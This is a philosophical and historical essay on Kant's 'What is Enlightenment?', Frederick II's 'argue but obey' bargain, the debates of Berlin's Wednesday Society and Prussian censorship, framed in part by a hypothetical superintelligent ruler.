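# Free Public Debate in Exchange for Obedience, from Kant's Frederick II to a Superintelligent Ruler

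## Kant's essay and the Prussia it was written in

In 1784, near the end of a short magazine essay, Immanuel Kant summarized how Frederick II of Prussia, or Frederick the Great, treated his subjects: "Argue as much as you will and about what you will; only obey!" The essay is *An Answer to the Question: What is Enlightenment?*, quoted here in Mary Gregor's translation. Kant was then sixty and a professor at Königsberg, on Prussia's Baltic coast.

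The sentence describes a bargain in which subjects may discuss everything in public, including religion and the king's own laws, in return for obeying the king's commands. Kant thought that a people living under such a king had more room to learn to think than a people with greater civil freedom, and he expected the habit of thinking to change the government eventually.

### A footnote in a quarrel about weddings

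Kant's essay grew out of a dispute over whether a clergyman had to preside at weddings. In 1783 the *Berlinische Monatsschrift*, a monthly and one of the main journals of the German Enlightenment, printed an unsigned article on the question by Johann Erich Biester, librarian of the royal library and one of the journal's two editors, as Schmidt (1989) recounts in *Kant, Mendelssohn, and the Question of Enlightenment*. Biester thought the clergyman's presence did harm because uneducated couples would believe they had made this one contract with God and all their others merely with men, and would take the others too lightly. He still wanted religion to have a role in civic life, and proposed new ceremonies that would give every civic duty some religious weight.

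Johann Friedrich Zöllner, a pastor and educational reformer, replied in the December issue. He argued that marriage was a pillar of public order and that this was a bad time to tinker with it, when people were already bewildering hearts and minds "under the name of enlightenment". In a footnote, he asked what enlightenment was. He wrote that this question should be answered before anyone starts enlightening others, and that he had never found it answered.

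The question reads more like a debater's jab than a request for philosophy, but the journal received philosophical answers. Moses Mendelssohn, the leading Jewish thinker of the German Enlightenment, published one in the September 1784 issue. Kant dated his own answer 30 September, and it came out in December. He explained in a footnote to *An Answer to the Question* that he had just seen a notice of Mendelssohn's piece but had not been able to read it, and that he would have held his own back if he had. The question then spread to other journals. Schmidt (2012), in *Kant and the Politics of Enlightenment*, retells the writer Christoph Martin Wieland's claim that he came across the question on a piece of waste paper he had picked up while on the toilet.

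Zöllner's question was also discussed in secret, apparently without Kant's knowledge, by the Wednesday Society, the club behind the journal. The Society had between twelve and twenty-four members, all men, and privately called itself the Society of Friends of Enlightenment. Its members included Biester, Zöllner, Mendelssohn, several clergymen, two of the jurists who were rewriting Prussia's civil code, and J. K. W. Möhsen, the king's doctor. They met twice a month in winter for a lecture or two at half past six, followed by dinner at about eight. The founding statute bound them to keep the discussions secret and to speak little even of the Society's existence. They wanted to enlighten the public but felt they had to hide from it, a contradiction that Schmidt puts near the centre of his account.

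On 17 December 1783 Möhsen read his colleagues a paper on why enlightenment had made so little headway with the public after more than forty years of freedom to think, speak and publish. The discussion lasted until April and became an argument about how much truth ordinary people could safely have. Mendelssohn challenged the worried members to find examples in history where enlightenment or free expression had done real harm to public happiness. Wloemer, a finance official, proposed the last phase of Greek and Roman history. The jurist Ernst Ferdinand Klein replied that for some classes of people a useful error could do more good than the truth. His colleague Carl Gottlieb Svarez hoped that nobody would explain hell and the devil away from the heart of the common man. Frederick had already pushed the Berlin Academy into holding a prize competition on a similar question, whether it is useful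 to deceive the people. Of the thirty-three essays the Academy considered, twenty answered no and thirteen answered yes, and it gave a prize to each side.

Most of the disputants assumed that educated men would enlighten everyone else. *Authority, Publicity, and the Spirit of Freedom*, a study of the debate around Kant's essay, argues that Kant broke with the Society on this point, and that for him the issue was authority, meaning who does a person's thinking, rather than how much truth the public could bear. That seems right, since Kant's complaint in the essay's opening paragraphs would stand even if the public's teachers taught it only truths.

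### The book, the spiritual adviser and the doctor

Kant defines enlightenment as "the human being's emergence from his self-incurred minority". By minority he means the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. It is self-incurred when a person has enough understanding and lacks only the resolution and courage to use it.

The German word, *Unmündigkeit*, comes from the law. It covered children and women of any age, whom a guardian (*Vormund*) had to represent in legal proceedings. Both words contain *Mund*, mouth, because the guardian speaks for someone who cannot speak in court. Nobody blames a child for being a child, so "self-incurred minority" was a strange phrase in 1784, and Kant presumably wanted it to be. He was accusing grown men of having given up speaking for themselves. Translators still disagree over the noun. Schmidt uses "immaturity", while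 Gregor uses "minority", which at least keeps the legal sense. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter written for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, rejects "minority" because it suggests youth, for which Kant had a separate word.

Kant gives a book, a spiritual adviser and a doctor as examples of guardians in his extended sense, those who think and decide for people who remain in minority. If I own "a book that understands for me", its author is my guardian, and I repeat what he says without working out whether it is true. If I have an adviser "who has a conscience for me", I do what he says is right without judging for myself. The doctor decides what I eat. Kant thinks the trouble is that this is comfortable: "I need not think, if only I can pay." A guardian need not be stupid, malicious or even wrong.

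Many of the guardians who think for other people have an interest in the arrangement. Kant compares them to keepers who have made their domestic animals dumb, shut them in a walking cart (the wheeled frame in which children of his day learned to walk), and warned them of the danger of stepping out. He thought the danger was small, since they would learn to walk after a few falls. But people who have never been allowed to use their own understanding become, for the time being, truly unable to use it, and someone who breaks free will at first make only an uncertain jump over the narrowest ditch.

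*Kant on Enlightenment* concedes that Kant goes too far with the example of the doctor. People have good reason to pay dieticians, and a society in which everybody worked out everything alone would be a poor one. The adviser who supplies a conscience is a much better case. To make Kant consistent, the chapter borrows a suggestion from the philosopher Axel Gelfert, who points to Kant's logic lectures. Kant allowed people to rely on the word of others about matters of experience, such as whether a great man has died, but not about questions that the understanding can settle by itself, which for him included moral questions. The lecture notes are not wholly consistent, at least about mathematics, so this is a reconstruction. It fits the weight that Kant gave to religion, which he saw as mostly a matter of duty. He called minority in religious matters the most harmful and most disgraceful kind.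 On this reading, a person can take the doctor's word about the liver but must still form his own opinion about right and wrong. Where the line between these two kinds of question falls will matter for any ruler who knows far more than the people he rules.

Kant's examples also happen to fit the Wednesday Society, whose members included authors, pastors and physicians. *Authority, Publicity, and the Spirit of Freedom* interprets them as an attack on the Society's whole way of thinking, which would replace bad books and pastors with better ones but still tell the public what to think. If Kant knew nothing of the Society's debates, as Schmidt believes, his criticism applied to it partly by luck.

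Kant saw enlightenment as a process still under way. He wrote that his own time was not an enlightened age, "but we do live in an age of enlightenment". He thought an individual would find it hard to escape minority alone, but that a public left free to talk would almost inevitably do so. He counted "the entire fair sex" among those who dread the step to majority, although the law put Prussian women under guardians. His friend Johann Georg Hamann objected to the remark in a private letter. In the *Anthropology* of 1798, Kant himself came to describe women's minority as the product of legal arrangements.

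### The king

Frederick reigned from 31 May 1740 until his death on 17 August 1786, and he was seventy-two when the essay appeared. He was an absolute king. He made the laws, chose and dismissed the ministers and commanded the army, and Prussia had no parliament or other representative body that could overrule him. He could also override the courts. Splice Today's *A Prussian Legal Tangle*, a popular retelling, describes how he jailed a group of judges over a verdict and ordered a panel of their colleagues to sentence them. The panel found that the judges had done nothing wrong, and the minister of justice, Karl Abraham Zedlitz, refused to issue the sentences, so Frederick issued them himself.

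Frederick was also a writer who liked the company of philosophers. In the winter before his accession he wrote the *Anti-Machiavel*, a book against deceitful princes, in which he argued that falseness cannot last before a public that "sees, hears, and divulges everything". After he became king, he feared the book would offend other rulers and begged Voltaire to buy up every edition, but Voltaire failed. When the materialist La Mettrie got into trouble in Leiden over his book *Man a Machine*, Frederick invited him to Berlin. Kant's essay alludes to that book in its closing words, about treating the human being as "more than a machine".

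Frederick's reign began with looser censorship and toleration of differing religious views, and the freedom always reached much further in religion than in politics. Kant's praise is also warmest on religion. He honours a prince who thinks it his duty "not to prescribe anything to human beings in religious matters", and who declines even to call himself tolerant, because the word is arrogant. Kant says such a prince can allow all this because he has "a well-disciplined and numerous army ready to guarantee public peace". Kant was writing about his own reigning king, in a journal that the king's librarian edited. Looking back after two hundred years in *Friedrich der Große als europäische Gestalt*, the historian Peter Baumgart found Frederick still controversial, credited with greatness and blamed for disastrous political effects.

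### Whether Frederick ever said it

Kant gives the maxim twice. It first appears in a list of people who forbid argument: the officer who wants his men to drill, the tax official who wants payment, and the clergyman who wants belief. Kant remarks in brackets that "only one ruler in the world" tells people to argue and obey. He does not name the ruler there, but nobody seriously doubts that he meant Frederick II, because he later calls his age "the century of Frederick" and repeats the maxim in praise of a monarch whom "we honor".

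It is unclear whether Frederick ever said these words. Schmidt, who knows the essay's background well, says only that Kant credited the maxim to him, and cites no letter, order or conversation in which the king said it. Kant mentions no occasion either. He probably condensed a policy into a sentence and attributed it to the king. The German verb in Kant's *Beantwortung der Frage*, *räsonniert*, has military overtones and can mean quibbling as well as reasoning, so the maxim allows subjects to grumble as well as philosophise.

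The English historian Thomas Babington Macaulay probably invented the better-known saying in which Frederick announces that he and his people have an agreement that they say what they please and he does what he pleases. The blog post *The wit of Macaulay, who wrote of Frederick II* found no source for it earlier than Macaulay's essay on Frederick in the *Edinburgh Review* of April 1842. Macaulay tied it to an anecdote, in print in London by 1832, in which the king orders his attendants to hang an insulting placard lower so that the crowd can read it. The saying is sometimes taken as confirmation of Kant's account, but if it is Macaulay's, it came more than half a century too late to be evidence for anything Kant heard. It also describes a king and people who simply leave each other alone, without the obedience Kant's subjects owe or the results he expected from their debate.

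Suppose that a superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than any person or human institution in nearly every field, held Frederick's place. It would have an open-ended mandate to act on its own judgment and the final say over everything that people now decide for themselves, from taxes and wars to who receives which medical treatment. Anyone could publish anything, including attacks on its decisions, but it would go on making them. Kant described Frederick's subjects as living under much the same terms, and he praised the arrangement because he believed that it was leading people out of minority. Would a superintelligence that offered those terms be keeping Kant's bargain, or would it be the most capable guardian anyone has ever had?

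## What may be said and what must be done

Kant reconciled free argument with obedience by distinguishing two uses that a person makes of reason. The public use, which a person makes "as a scholar before the entire public of the world of readers", must always be free. He makes private use of his reason "in a certain civil post or office with which he is entrusted", and a government may restrict this use, often very narrowly, without doing enlightenment much harm. A tax official uses his reason publicly when he publishes an article on the injustice of the salt tax, and privately when he works out in his office what a household owes.

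Most people would reverse Kant's labels, calling the official's work for the state public and the article he writes in his spare time private. The lawyers of Kant's day would have agreed, because in jurisprudence "public" meant pertaining to the state. Schmidt (1992), in *What Enlightenment Was*, traces Kant's two words to different sources. Kant took "public" from the writers and editors around journals like the *Berlinische Monatsschrift*, who meant by it the people who bought, read and argued about books. His "private" is closer to Roman law, which treated the private sphere as the sphere of contracts. In that sphere, people hand over their talents to someone else for a common purpose, as an officer does to an army or a pastor to a church.

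Kant explains that some of a commonwealth's business needs "a certain mechanism", in which some people must behave passively so that the government can direct them "through an artful unanimity, to public ends". A person in that position reasons from instructions he did not choose and speaks in somebody else's name, so his reasoning is private however many people are listening. A congregation, Kant writes, "however large a gathering it may be, is still only a domestic gathering". By the same principle, a pamphlet with thirty readers would be public, because its author speaks in his own name to anyone who can read.

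In his notes for a Wednesday Society discussion of Kant's essay, Mendelssohn called Kant's distinction between public and private uses of reason "somewhat strange" and reworded it as a contrast between "extravocational" and "vocational" uses. His version is clearer, but it does not cover quite the same ground. An official who complains about the salt tax at dinner is off duty but is not addressing the reading public, so neither of Kant's terms covers what he says. Nor do they cover the debates of the Wednesday Society itself, whose learned members had promised to keep them secret. Hamann attacked the distinction in a letter before the year was out. Michel Foucault later thought it reversed the usual idea of freedom of conscience, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) calls the term "private use of reason" confusing.

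### The officer, the taxpayer and the clergyman

In Kant's example, an officer who receives an order on duty must carry it out, and Kant thinks it would be ruinous for him to debate aloud whether the order was appropriate or useful. Later, as a scholar, the officer may publish remarks on errors in the military service for his public to judge, and nobody can fairly stop him. Kant restricts what the officer says and does at his post, but does not ask him to think the order is a good one.

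Kant holds that a citizen must pay the taxes the state imposes on him but may publish his view that they are inappropriate or even unjust. The state may still punish "an impertinent censure of such levies when he is to pay them", because it could set off general insubordination.

The taxpayer fits Kant's definition badly because he holds no post and nobody has employed him. Schmidt counts him among the people who have entered into a contract, because citizens have agreed to pay what the state demands. That suits the political theory of the period, which traced the state to an original agreement, but no Prussian taxpayer had been asked for his consent. Kant presumably included him because he too is a passive member of the commonwealth while the state collects his taxes.

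Kant writes most about the clergyman, who must teach his catechism class and preach to his congregation according to the creed of his church, because the church hired him on that condition. As a scholar, the clergyman is completely free to publish what he thinks is wrong with the creed and how the church could be better organised, and Kant says he "is even called upon" to do so. Kant thinks it would be absurd for the people's spiritual guardians to be minors themselves.

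Kant thinks an honest pastor can teach doctrine he does not fully believe. The pastor presents it in the church's name, saying, "Our church teaches this or that; here are the arguments it uses," and draws from it whatever practical lessons will help his congregation. Kant says this need not trouble the pastor's conscience, because it is "not altogether impossible that truth may lie concealed" in the doctrine, and because the doctrine contains nothing contrary to inner religion.

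If the pastor comes to believe that the creed contains something contrary to inner religion, he must resign, but doubt alone does not oblige him to. Kant does not define "inner religion" in the essay. If it means duty, as his view of religion suggests, a pastor who finds the doctrine of the Trinity unproven could presumably go on teaching it, while one who concludes that his creed commands something immoral could not. Kant's wording does not make clear whether a pastor who is certain that a doctrine is false but harmless may stay.

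These details are Kant's response to a dispute over the oath Prussian pastors had to swear to their church's basic doctrines before taking up a post. Mendelssohn had recently argued in his book *Jerusalem* that such oaths invite hypocrisy, because a man may come to doubt what he once swore to. Zöllner, whose footnote had started the debate on enlightenment, replied that a church, like any other society, may require its members to affirm its principles. Kant agreed with Zöllner about what a pastor owes while he holds the post, and with both men that a church could not bind itself to an unalterable creed. His wording partly answers Mendelssohn's worry about hypocrisy, but only if the pastor really does say "our church teaches". A congregation that hears doctrine from the pulpit every week will probably assume that he believes it.

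Kant offers no such exit to the officer or the taxpayer. Schmidt points out that he does not say whether an officer could resign rather than carry out an order, or whether a citizen could renounce his citizenship rather than support his government's actions. Following the Kant scholar Eberhard Günter Schulz, Schmidt suspects that Kant designed the distinction for the dispute over oaths and never worked it out for other cases. This is plausible, and would explain why the taxpayer fits it so awkwardly. But the omission leaves a large gap in the bargain, because a pastor can leave his church and remain a Prussian, while a taxpayer can escape the king's commands only by leaving the country. Everyone under a superintelligent sovereign would be in the taxpayer's position, and might have no other country to go to.

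### What Prussia already allowed

Kant was describing existing policy as much as proposing a new one. Zedlitz, Frederick's minister of justice, also headed the Spiritual Department, which supervised the churches and higher education. In 1776 he ruled on the writings of the clergyman Johann August Starck of Königsberg, and in 1783 on those of another clergyman, Johann Heinrich Schulz, who had written a book on morals for all people without distinction of religion. Schmidt reports that Zedlitz held both times that clergymen could write whatever they pleased in theological or philosophical works for the reading public, so long as they kept these scholarly opinions apart from their parish duties. Kant must have known of the rulings, since he lived in the same town as Starck, had reviewed Schulz's book, and had dedicated the *Critique of Pure Reason* to Zedlitz.

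The rule gives the state considerable power over the pulpit. In July 1788, two years after Frederick's death, the Prussian government issued an Edict on Religion that forbade clergymen to preach heterodox ideas such as Unitarianism. *The Enlightenment on Trial*, a study of the affair, describes the many pamphlets in which enlightened writers across Germany denounced the edict as an attack on reason. But a ban on what a pastor may preach restricts only what Kant called the private use of reason, which in 1784 he had said governments could restrict narrowly. On his principles, the pamphleteers had a stronger case against limits on what the same pastor could print.

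Kant also had a nearer model for the political side of the bargain. In April 1784, eight months before his essay appeared, the *Berlinische Monatsschrift* printed an unsigned article on freedom of thought and of the press, addressed to princes, ministers and writers. Klein, who had defended useful errors in the Wednesday Society, later claimed to have written it. *Zensur, öffentliche Meinung und Politik in der Berliner Spätaufklärung*, Tortarolo's study of Berlin's censors, quotes Klein's claim that the freedom to think aloud is the surest bulwark of the Prussian state. Klein argued that when the king ordered the suppression of writings against the state, he meant only those that attacked the state itself, betrayed it to its enemies, released subjects from their duty of obedience or stirred up civil unrest. Klein thought modest judgments on the measures of the prince and his servants were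 permissible.

This is very nearly Kant's bargain. Klein's examples included military officers and writers on religion, and he urged rulers who had made themselves guardians over their subjects to grant the freedom Frederick had granted. Kant wrote for the same journal and may well have read the article, though the parallels do not prove that he borrowed from it. Klein, however, thought that some publications lay outside the freedom of the press, and he added that not every truth is equally useful at all times and in all circumstances. Kant's essay lists no forbidden publications and has no such proviso.

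Others thought that Prussia allowed much less than this. In a 1769 letter to the Berlin publisher Friedrich Nicolai, the dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing complained that Prussian freedom was only the freedom to make "as many idiotic remarks against religion as one wants". He thought people could write more freely about politics in Vienna, France and Denmark. The discussion of censorship had opened up by the time Kant wrote, fifteen years later, but Lessing's remark is a reason to think that the taxpayer's freedom was less secure in practice than the clergyman's.

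### Why thinking needs readers

In 1784 Kant said that only the public use of reason can bring about enlightenment, but he said little about why. In *What Does It Mean to Orient Oneself in Thinking?* (1786), he rejected the idea that a subject could go on thinking for himself in silence whatever the censor did. The essay appeared in the *Berlinische Monatsschrift* shortly after Frederick's death. It was Kant's contribution to a quarrel in which the philosopher Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi had accused Lessing, by then dead, of a godless fatalism, and Mendelssohn had defended him. Jacobi trusted faith over reason. Kant held that reason alone must guide our thinking, though he denied that it could supply the proofs of God's existence that Mendelssohn wanted.

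Near the end of the essay, Kant responds to people who say that a government can take away the freedom to speak or write but never the freedom to think. He asks how much we would think, and how correctly, if we did not think in community with others, telling them our thoughts and hearing theirs. He concludes that a power that takes away people's freedom to communicate their thoughts in public also takes away their freedom to think. He gives the reason more plainly in the *Anthropology* of 1798, where he says that we have no better way to check our judgments than to compare them with other people's, and that this is perhaps the main reason scholars call so urgently for freedom to publish. A mistake feels just like an insight to the person making it, so someone who never learns what others make of his ideas has little chance of telling the two apart.

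The 1786 essay also defines thinking for oneself in a way that makes it less solitary than it sounds. Before accepting something, a person should ask whether he could make his ground for accepting it a universal principle for the use of reason. A man who believes a doctrine because his pastor told him to would have to ask whether everyone should believe whatever their pastors tell them. Since pastors contradict each other, the answer is no. The test requires little learning. Kant thought it was easy to teach to individuals, but slow and difficult to spread through a whole age.

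Kant names state compulsion and self-appointed religious guardians as outside threats to this sort of thinking. The guardians need no force, because they can instil prescribed formulas and a fear of inquiry early enough in life. He also warns that thinkers who refuse to submit to any laws of reason cause so much confusion that the authorities step in and take away their freedom.

Onora O'Neill built her account of the 1784 distinction on this link between reasoning and communication in *The Public Use of Reason* (1986). Schmidt quotes her as saying that Kant's private sphere is "never a conception of the merely individual or personal". On her reading, reasoning is private when it takes for granted some authority that it does not examine. An officer reasons that since these are his orders, he should take the hill by noon. A pastor reasons that since the creed teaches the resurrection, his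 parishioners should not fear death. Both may reason well from that point on, but their reasoning is incomplete because it gives an outsider who does not accept the army's or the church's authority no reason to accept the conclusion. Public reasoning addresses anyone at all, so it cannot rely on an authority it takes for granted.

This reading helps with the taxpayer. He holds no office, but his belief that he must pay because the king has decreed it rests on unexamined authority as much as the officer's does. The reading also makes sense of Kant's remark that a large congregation is still a domestic gathering. But Kant defines the public use of reason by the writer's capacity and audience, without mentioning his premises. A theologian who publishes a treatise arguing only from scripture is using his reason publicly by Kant's definition and privately by O'Neill's. Her version seems to better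 explain why Kant cared about the distinction, even if his wording in 1784 does not always match it.

Many defenders of free speech start from the individual's right to express himself, but Kant, as O'Neill reads him, treats open discussion as one of the conditions under which reasons can gain any authority over people. On this reading, a government that closes the discussion damages its subjects' ability to judge, including whether they ought to obey it.

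### Where the line gives trouble

The taxpayer at the counter may print the sentence "this tax is unjust", but the state may punish him for saying it as he hands over the money. Kant justifies this by the risk of general insubordination, but a pamphlet that reaches hundreds of people in the week before a tax falls due seems more likely to cause that than one man's complaint. If the risk alone justifies punishment, it also justifies punishing pamphlets, which Kant rules out. Kant could say instead that a man who argues at the counter is holding up the payment, so his words are part of an act of resistance, while the pamphlet does not interfere with collection. That is a reasonable rule about time and place, but it does not settle the case of a pamphlet that urges readers not to pay. Klein's article would have let the state suppress such a pamphlet, and Kant's essay does not mention the possibility.

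*Argue, or obey?*, a commentary in the journal First Things, states the general complaint bluntly: "As soon as one tries to enact his thoughts, obedience kicks in." It adds that Kant splits each citizen in two, so that an officer can condemn an order he abhors in print and still carry it out. This is a fair description of Kant's proposal, though he would have replied that discussion changes the orders themselves in time. The commentary is less fair when it accuses him of pushing the church into the private realm as though he had singled it out, since he put the army and the tax office there as well.

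Timing is a more serious difficulty. An officer has minutes to carry out an order, while an article takes weeks to print and perhaps years to change anything, so the freedom to publish can correct a bad policy but cannot stop a bad order. Kant avoids the hardest version of the problem, an order to do something wicked, because his officer wants to dispute only whether an order is appropriate or useful. The rule for the clergyman suggests that an officer who received a wicked order would have to refuse or resign. Kant came close to saying this in a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he wrote that when human beings command something evil in itself, we may not and ought not obey them. So the obedience in the bargain was never quite unconditional, though a reader of the 1784 essay alone could reasonably think it was.

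Zedlitz's refusal to sentence the judges in 1779 was a case of this kind. Read literally, Kant's essay requires a minister on duty to obey or, at most, resign. Zedlitz did neither, and was still in his post four years later, when he ruled on Schulz's book.

Kant uses *Gelehrter*, "scholar" or "learned man", for a role that anyone may take up, though the word could easily have meant a professor. His officer, taxpayer and clergyman all write as scholars in their spare time. Other members of Berlin's enlightened circle wanted narrower public debate. Johann Heinrich von Carmer, who ran the revision of Prussia's laws, welcomed printed proposals from skilled people who were competent in the subject. He also wrote, in a 1781 letter that Tortarolo quotes, that he could not be indifferent to pieces that served only to confuse the public.

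Klein and his colleague Svarez went further in the Wednesday Society. They wanted the censor to consider who would read a book and ignore whether it was true. Svarez thought the censor should work out how much enlightenment suited the understanding of each class. He saw a need to censor writing for the general public, but not scholarly books and journals. In Klein's example, an author claims that a soldier's oath binds him to nothing he did not already owe as a citizen. The censor must ban this claim in a book of morals for the common man, even if he agrees with it, but can allow it in a philosophical treatise, since soldiers will not read it. The schoolmaster Friedrich Gedike, who edited the journal with Biester, told the same circle that equal enlightenment for everybody was as undesirable as equality of ranks, and fortunately just as impossible.

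These men were working on a legal code that gave people rights according to their estate, so it is perhaps unsurprising that they wanted access to truth to depend on estate too. They did not persuade the whole Society. Mendelssohn, Nicolai and the archivist Christian Wilhelm Dohm argued for abolishing censorship, while Svarez, Wloemer and the theologian Johann Joachim Spalding warned of writings that reached people who could not understand or test them.

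Mendelssohn expresses more worry in his published essay than in his vote. He distinguishes the enlightenment of man as man, which is the same for every rank, from the enlightenment of man as citizen, which has to suit each person's place in society. Some truths that are useful to a person as a human being may harm him as a citizen. How serious this conflict is depends on the kind of truth. People need some truths in order to be human at all, and sink to the level of beasts without them, while other truths merely make them better and finer creatures. Mendelssohn calls a state unhappy if truths of the first kind cannot spread through every class without endangering the constitution. "Here philosophy lays its hand on its mouth!" he writes. If spreading a truth of the second kind would tear down the religion and morality that people live by, he thinks a lover of virtue will tolerate prejudice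 instead.

It is unclear how far Mendelssohn wanted the state to enforce any of this. In his earlier vote he had asked whether respect for useful prejudices should be enforced by law and censors or left to each person's discretion, and he clearly leaned towards discretion. The essay fits that view if writers impose the silence on themselves. Kant saw no need even for that. According to Schmidt, Kant leaves the enlightenment of man to scholars writing for the world and the enlightenment of the citizen to people at their posts, and the two need not conflict as long as they stay separate. Klein and Svarez distinguished between ranks, so that some people could read what others could not, whereas Kant distinguished between two roles that anyone could take.

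In practice, few people could use this freedom. Berlin had two bookshops in 1752 and twenty-six in 1792, so the reading public was growing fast, but the journals still wrote for the educated. One editor boasted in 1781 that his readers were merchants, lawyers, officers and one learned lady, and no humble folk. Outsiders who tried to publish could get into trouble. In the summer of 1783 an obscure physician named Uhden started a fortnightly newspaper on Freemasonry and its more occult interests, with a print run of five hundred, large for the time. The city's leading Freemasons complained to the minister Ewald Friedrich von Hertzberg, who made the censor withdraw his approval. Uhden protested that he had obeyed the censorship edict of 1749 by printing nothing against the state, good morals or any private person. Tortarolo thinks he was right about the law, but the paper still closed.

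## What secured the freedom: an army and the will of one king

Uhden lost his newspaper because a minister wanted it closed, whatever the censorship edict allowed. Near the end of his essay, Kant writes that only a ruler who is himself enlightened, and so "not afraid of phantoms", and who also has a "well-disciplined and numerous army", can safely tell his subjects to argue as much as they like and obey. Kant adds that a republic, which he calls a free state (*Freistaat*), may not dare to say this.

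Frederick inherited an army of about 80,000 soldiers and left one of about 190,000, in a kingdom of fewer than six million people. The army protected the king's side of the bargain by guaranteeing public peace, but Kant names no law, court or assembly that would make the king keep tolerating debate if he changed his mind.

### How an army could make thought freer

Kant admits that his claim sounds paradoxical. He says that a people's freedom of spirit, the freedom to think and discuss, has space "to expand to its full capacity" when they have less civil freedom, roughly the freedom to act as they choose and take part in running the state. Greater civil freedom seems to help freedom of spirit, he says, but in fact "puts up insurmountable barriers to it".

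Kant does not spell out why the army mattered, but the rest of the essay supplies most of the steps. Public argument can lead to disorder, so the state may punish a man who denounces a tax as he pays it. A government that fears disorder will try to silence the arguments that might cause it. Frederick had less need to, because his subjects would pay their taxes and drill whatever they had been reading, and his soldiers could force them if they refused. The army let him treat what people wrote as separate from what they did. But a nervous king could send the same army after the authors, so Kant also requires the ruler to be enlightened enough to see that debate is harmless.

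It is less clear why a republic could not do the same. Schmidt takes Kant to mean that a republic has no large army to fall back on when argument gets out of hand. If that were the only barrier, it would hardly be insurmountable, because a republic could hire soldiers. Perhaps Kant also thought that citizens' opinions decide what a republic does, so a pamphlet that persuades enough of them can change the law or bring down the government. Those in power then have a strong motive to control pamphlets. On this reading, Frederick's subjects could say what they liked because it made no immediate difference to what he did. Kant, who compared free thinking to a seed growing inside a hard shell, did expect it to make a difference in the long run.

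The essay also contains a better reason, though Kant does not connect it with the army. A king with an army can protect the minority who think for themselves from people who have not yet learned to. Kant warns that a public brought up under guardians may turn on the few who try to free it, if other guardians stir it up. He adds that a revolution can end despotism but will not reform people's thinking, because new prejudices will "harness the great unthinking masses" just as the old ones did. If people gain power before they have learned to think for themselves, they may use it to silence those who have.

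Jean-Jacques Rousseau's case, which Kant does not mention here, fits this argument well. In 1762 the republic of Geneva, his birthplace, burned *Émile* and *The Social Contract* and ordered his arrest. He found refuge in Neuchâtel, a small principality that belonged to Frederick. Three years later, after the local pastor had turned the village against him, people threw stones at his house and he fled again. Frederick had protected him from the authorities but had not changed what the villagers thought.

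### Argument, description or compliment

The paradox holds up poorly as a general claim about governments. Britain let its licensing law lapse in 1695, and by 1784 its newspapers attacked ministers freely, although the courts could still punish printers for seditious libel. Parliament controlled taxation and distrusted large standing armies, so Britain had far more civil freedom than Prussia and a freer political press. Kant could reply that an outspoken press is not the same as freedom of spirit, since writers in a free state argue to win and may never question their own party's assumptions. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim much harder to test and doesn't justify the word "insurmountable".

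Denmark, an absolute monarchy, fits Kant's claim better. In 1770 Johann Friedrich Struensee, the king's physician, who had taken control of the government, abolished censorship altogether. His enemies overthrew and executed him in 1772, and the government soon restricted the press again. An absolute government could evidently free the press quickly and restrict it again almost as quickly.

Kant later proposed, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), that standing armies should in time disappear completely, partly because hiring men to kill or be killed uses them as machines. His 1784 essay ends with the hope that governments will treat the human being as "more than a machine", so he probably meant its reliance on an army to be temporary.

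The passage makes more sense as a description of Prussia. Kant points to "a shining example" of a monarch who lets his subjects criticise even his laws. He probably had the new law code in mind, since the government began publishing a draft in 1784 and invited comments.

Kant's essay also complimented Frederick. Schmidt mentions the political theorist John Christian Laursen's suggestion that Kant chose religion as his main subject because Frederick's censors would object to it least. Schmidt thinks the dispute over pastors' oaths is enough to explain the choice, though both explanations could be true. Kant may also have had Frederick's heir in mind, since Frederick was old and ailing and people had reason to fear that his nephew would be less tolerant. Kant writes that a prince who leaves people free in religion deserves to be praised "by a grateful world and by posterity", which may have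 been meant to encourage the nephew to do the same.

Foster (2015) argues in *Kant's Machiavellian Moment* that the prince is the real audience of Kant's essay. He thinks it would have been naive to ask a ruler to give up power because reason required it. Kant instead tells the prince that scholars' squabbles are beneath him and that civil order depends on obedience, not agreement. Officials can disagree with each other in their own time as long as they do their duty, and the army is there if they fail to do it.

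Kant's essay gives Foster's reading good support. It appeals to a king's pride by saying that a monarch who subjects his people's religious writings to government inspection "infringes upon his majesty" and lays himself open to the reproach that Caesar is not above the grammarians. But Foster's reading doesn't easily explain the essay's opening, where Kant complains about people who pay others to think for them, because that complaint is no use to a king who wants advice on keeping order. Kant seems more likely to have been addressing both the king and the public, and to have included the sentence about the army to reassure the king, in which case it doesn't need to be true of every republic.

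### Hamann's letter

Kant's friend Hamann, a deeply religious critic of the Enlightenment, read the essay almost as soon as it came out. He worked in Frederick's customs service, so he knew the tax official's side of the bargain. On 18 December 1784 he wrote to Christian Jacob Kraus, a former student of Kant's who taught at the university and had sent him the December issue.

*Hamann's letter to Kraus* (1999), in Green's translation, opens with jokes about the "Kantian style". Hamann then points out that Kant's motto, *Sapere aude*, has a companion in *Noli admirari* (roughly, "don't be dazzled"), which comes "from the very same source", the Roman poet Horace. He was presumably thinking of Kant's praise for the king. He adds that he will gladly let Plato guide his understanding, with a pinch of salt, and that doing so does not make him guilty of a lack of courage. Kant had treated reliance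 on a guide as a sign of laziness or cowardice, but Hamann thought a person could choose a guide freely and without shame.

Hamann's main objection is that Kant blames the wards instead of their guardian. As First Things' *Hamann, Kant, Enlightenment* quotes him, the fault lies "in the blindness of his guardian who pretends to see" and who must therefore answer for everyone's guilt. Hamann asks what right a man philosophising by his stove in a nightcap has to call the wards cowards when their guardian has a large, well-disciplined army to guarantee his infallibility. He treats the army, which Kant had said protected free debate, as a reason people keep quiet.

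Kant and Hamann both noticed that Frederick had no need to fear his subjects. Kant thought this allowed the king to be generous, but Hamann thought it showed how little the subjects counted, and wrote that the guardian sees his dependents "merely as shadows of his own greatness". Hamann also attacked the distinction between public and private uses of reason, comparing the public use to a splendid dessert and the private use to daily bread. People spend most of their lives at their posts, and he did not see what good it did him to own a festive garment of freedom if he had to wear a slave's smock at home.

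Kant has a partial answer. The army enforced taxes and orders, but no soldier stopped a Prussian from reading the *Berlinische Monatsschrift* and forming his own opinion of the Trinity, so anyone who failed to do so could not blame the army. This answer holds only while the king leaves writers and readers alone, and only for the subjects on which he does. Hamann, for example, found no publisher willing to risk *Au Salomon de Prusse*, a French satire he addressed to the king in 1772, and his criticism of Kant stayed in a private letter.

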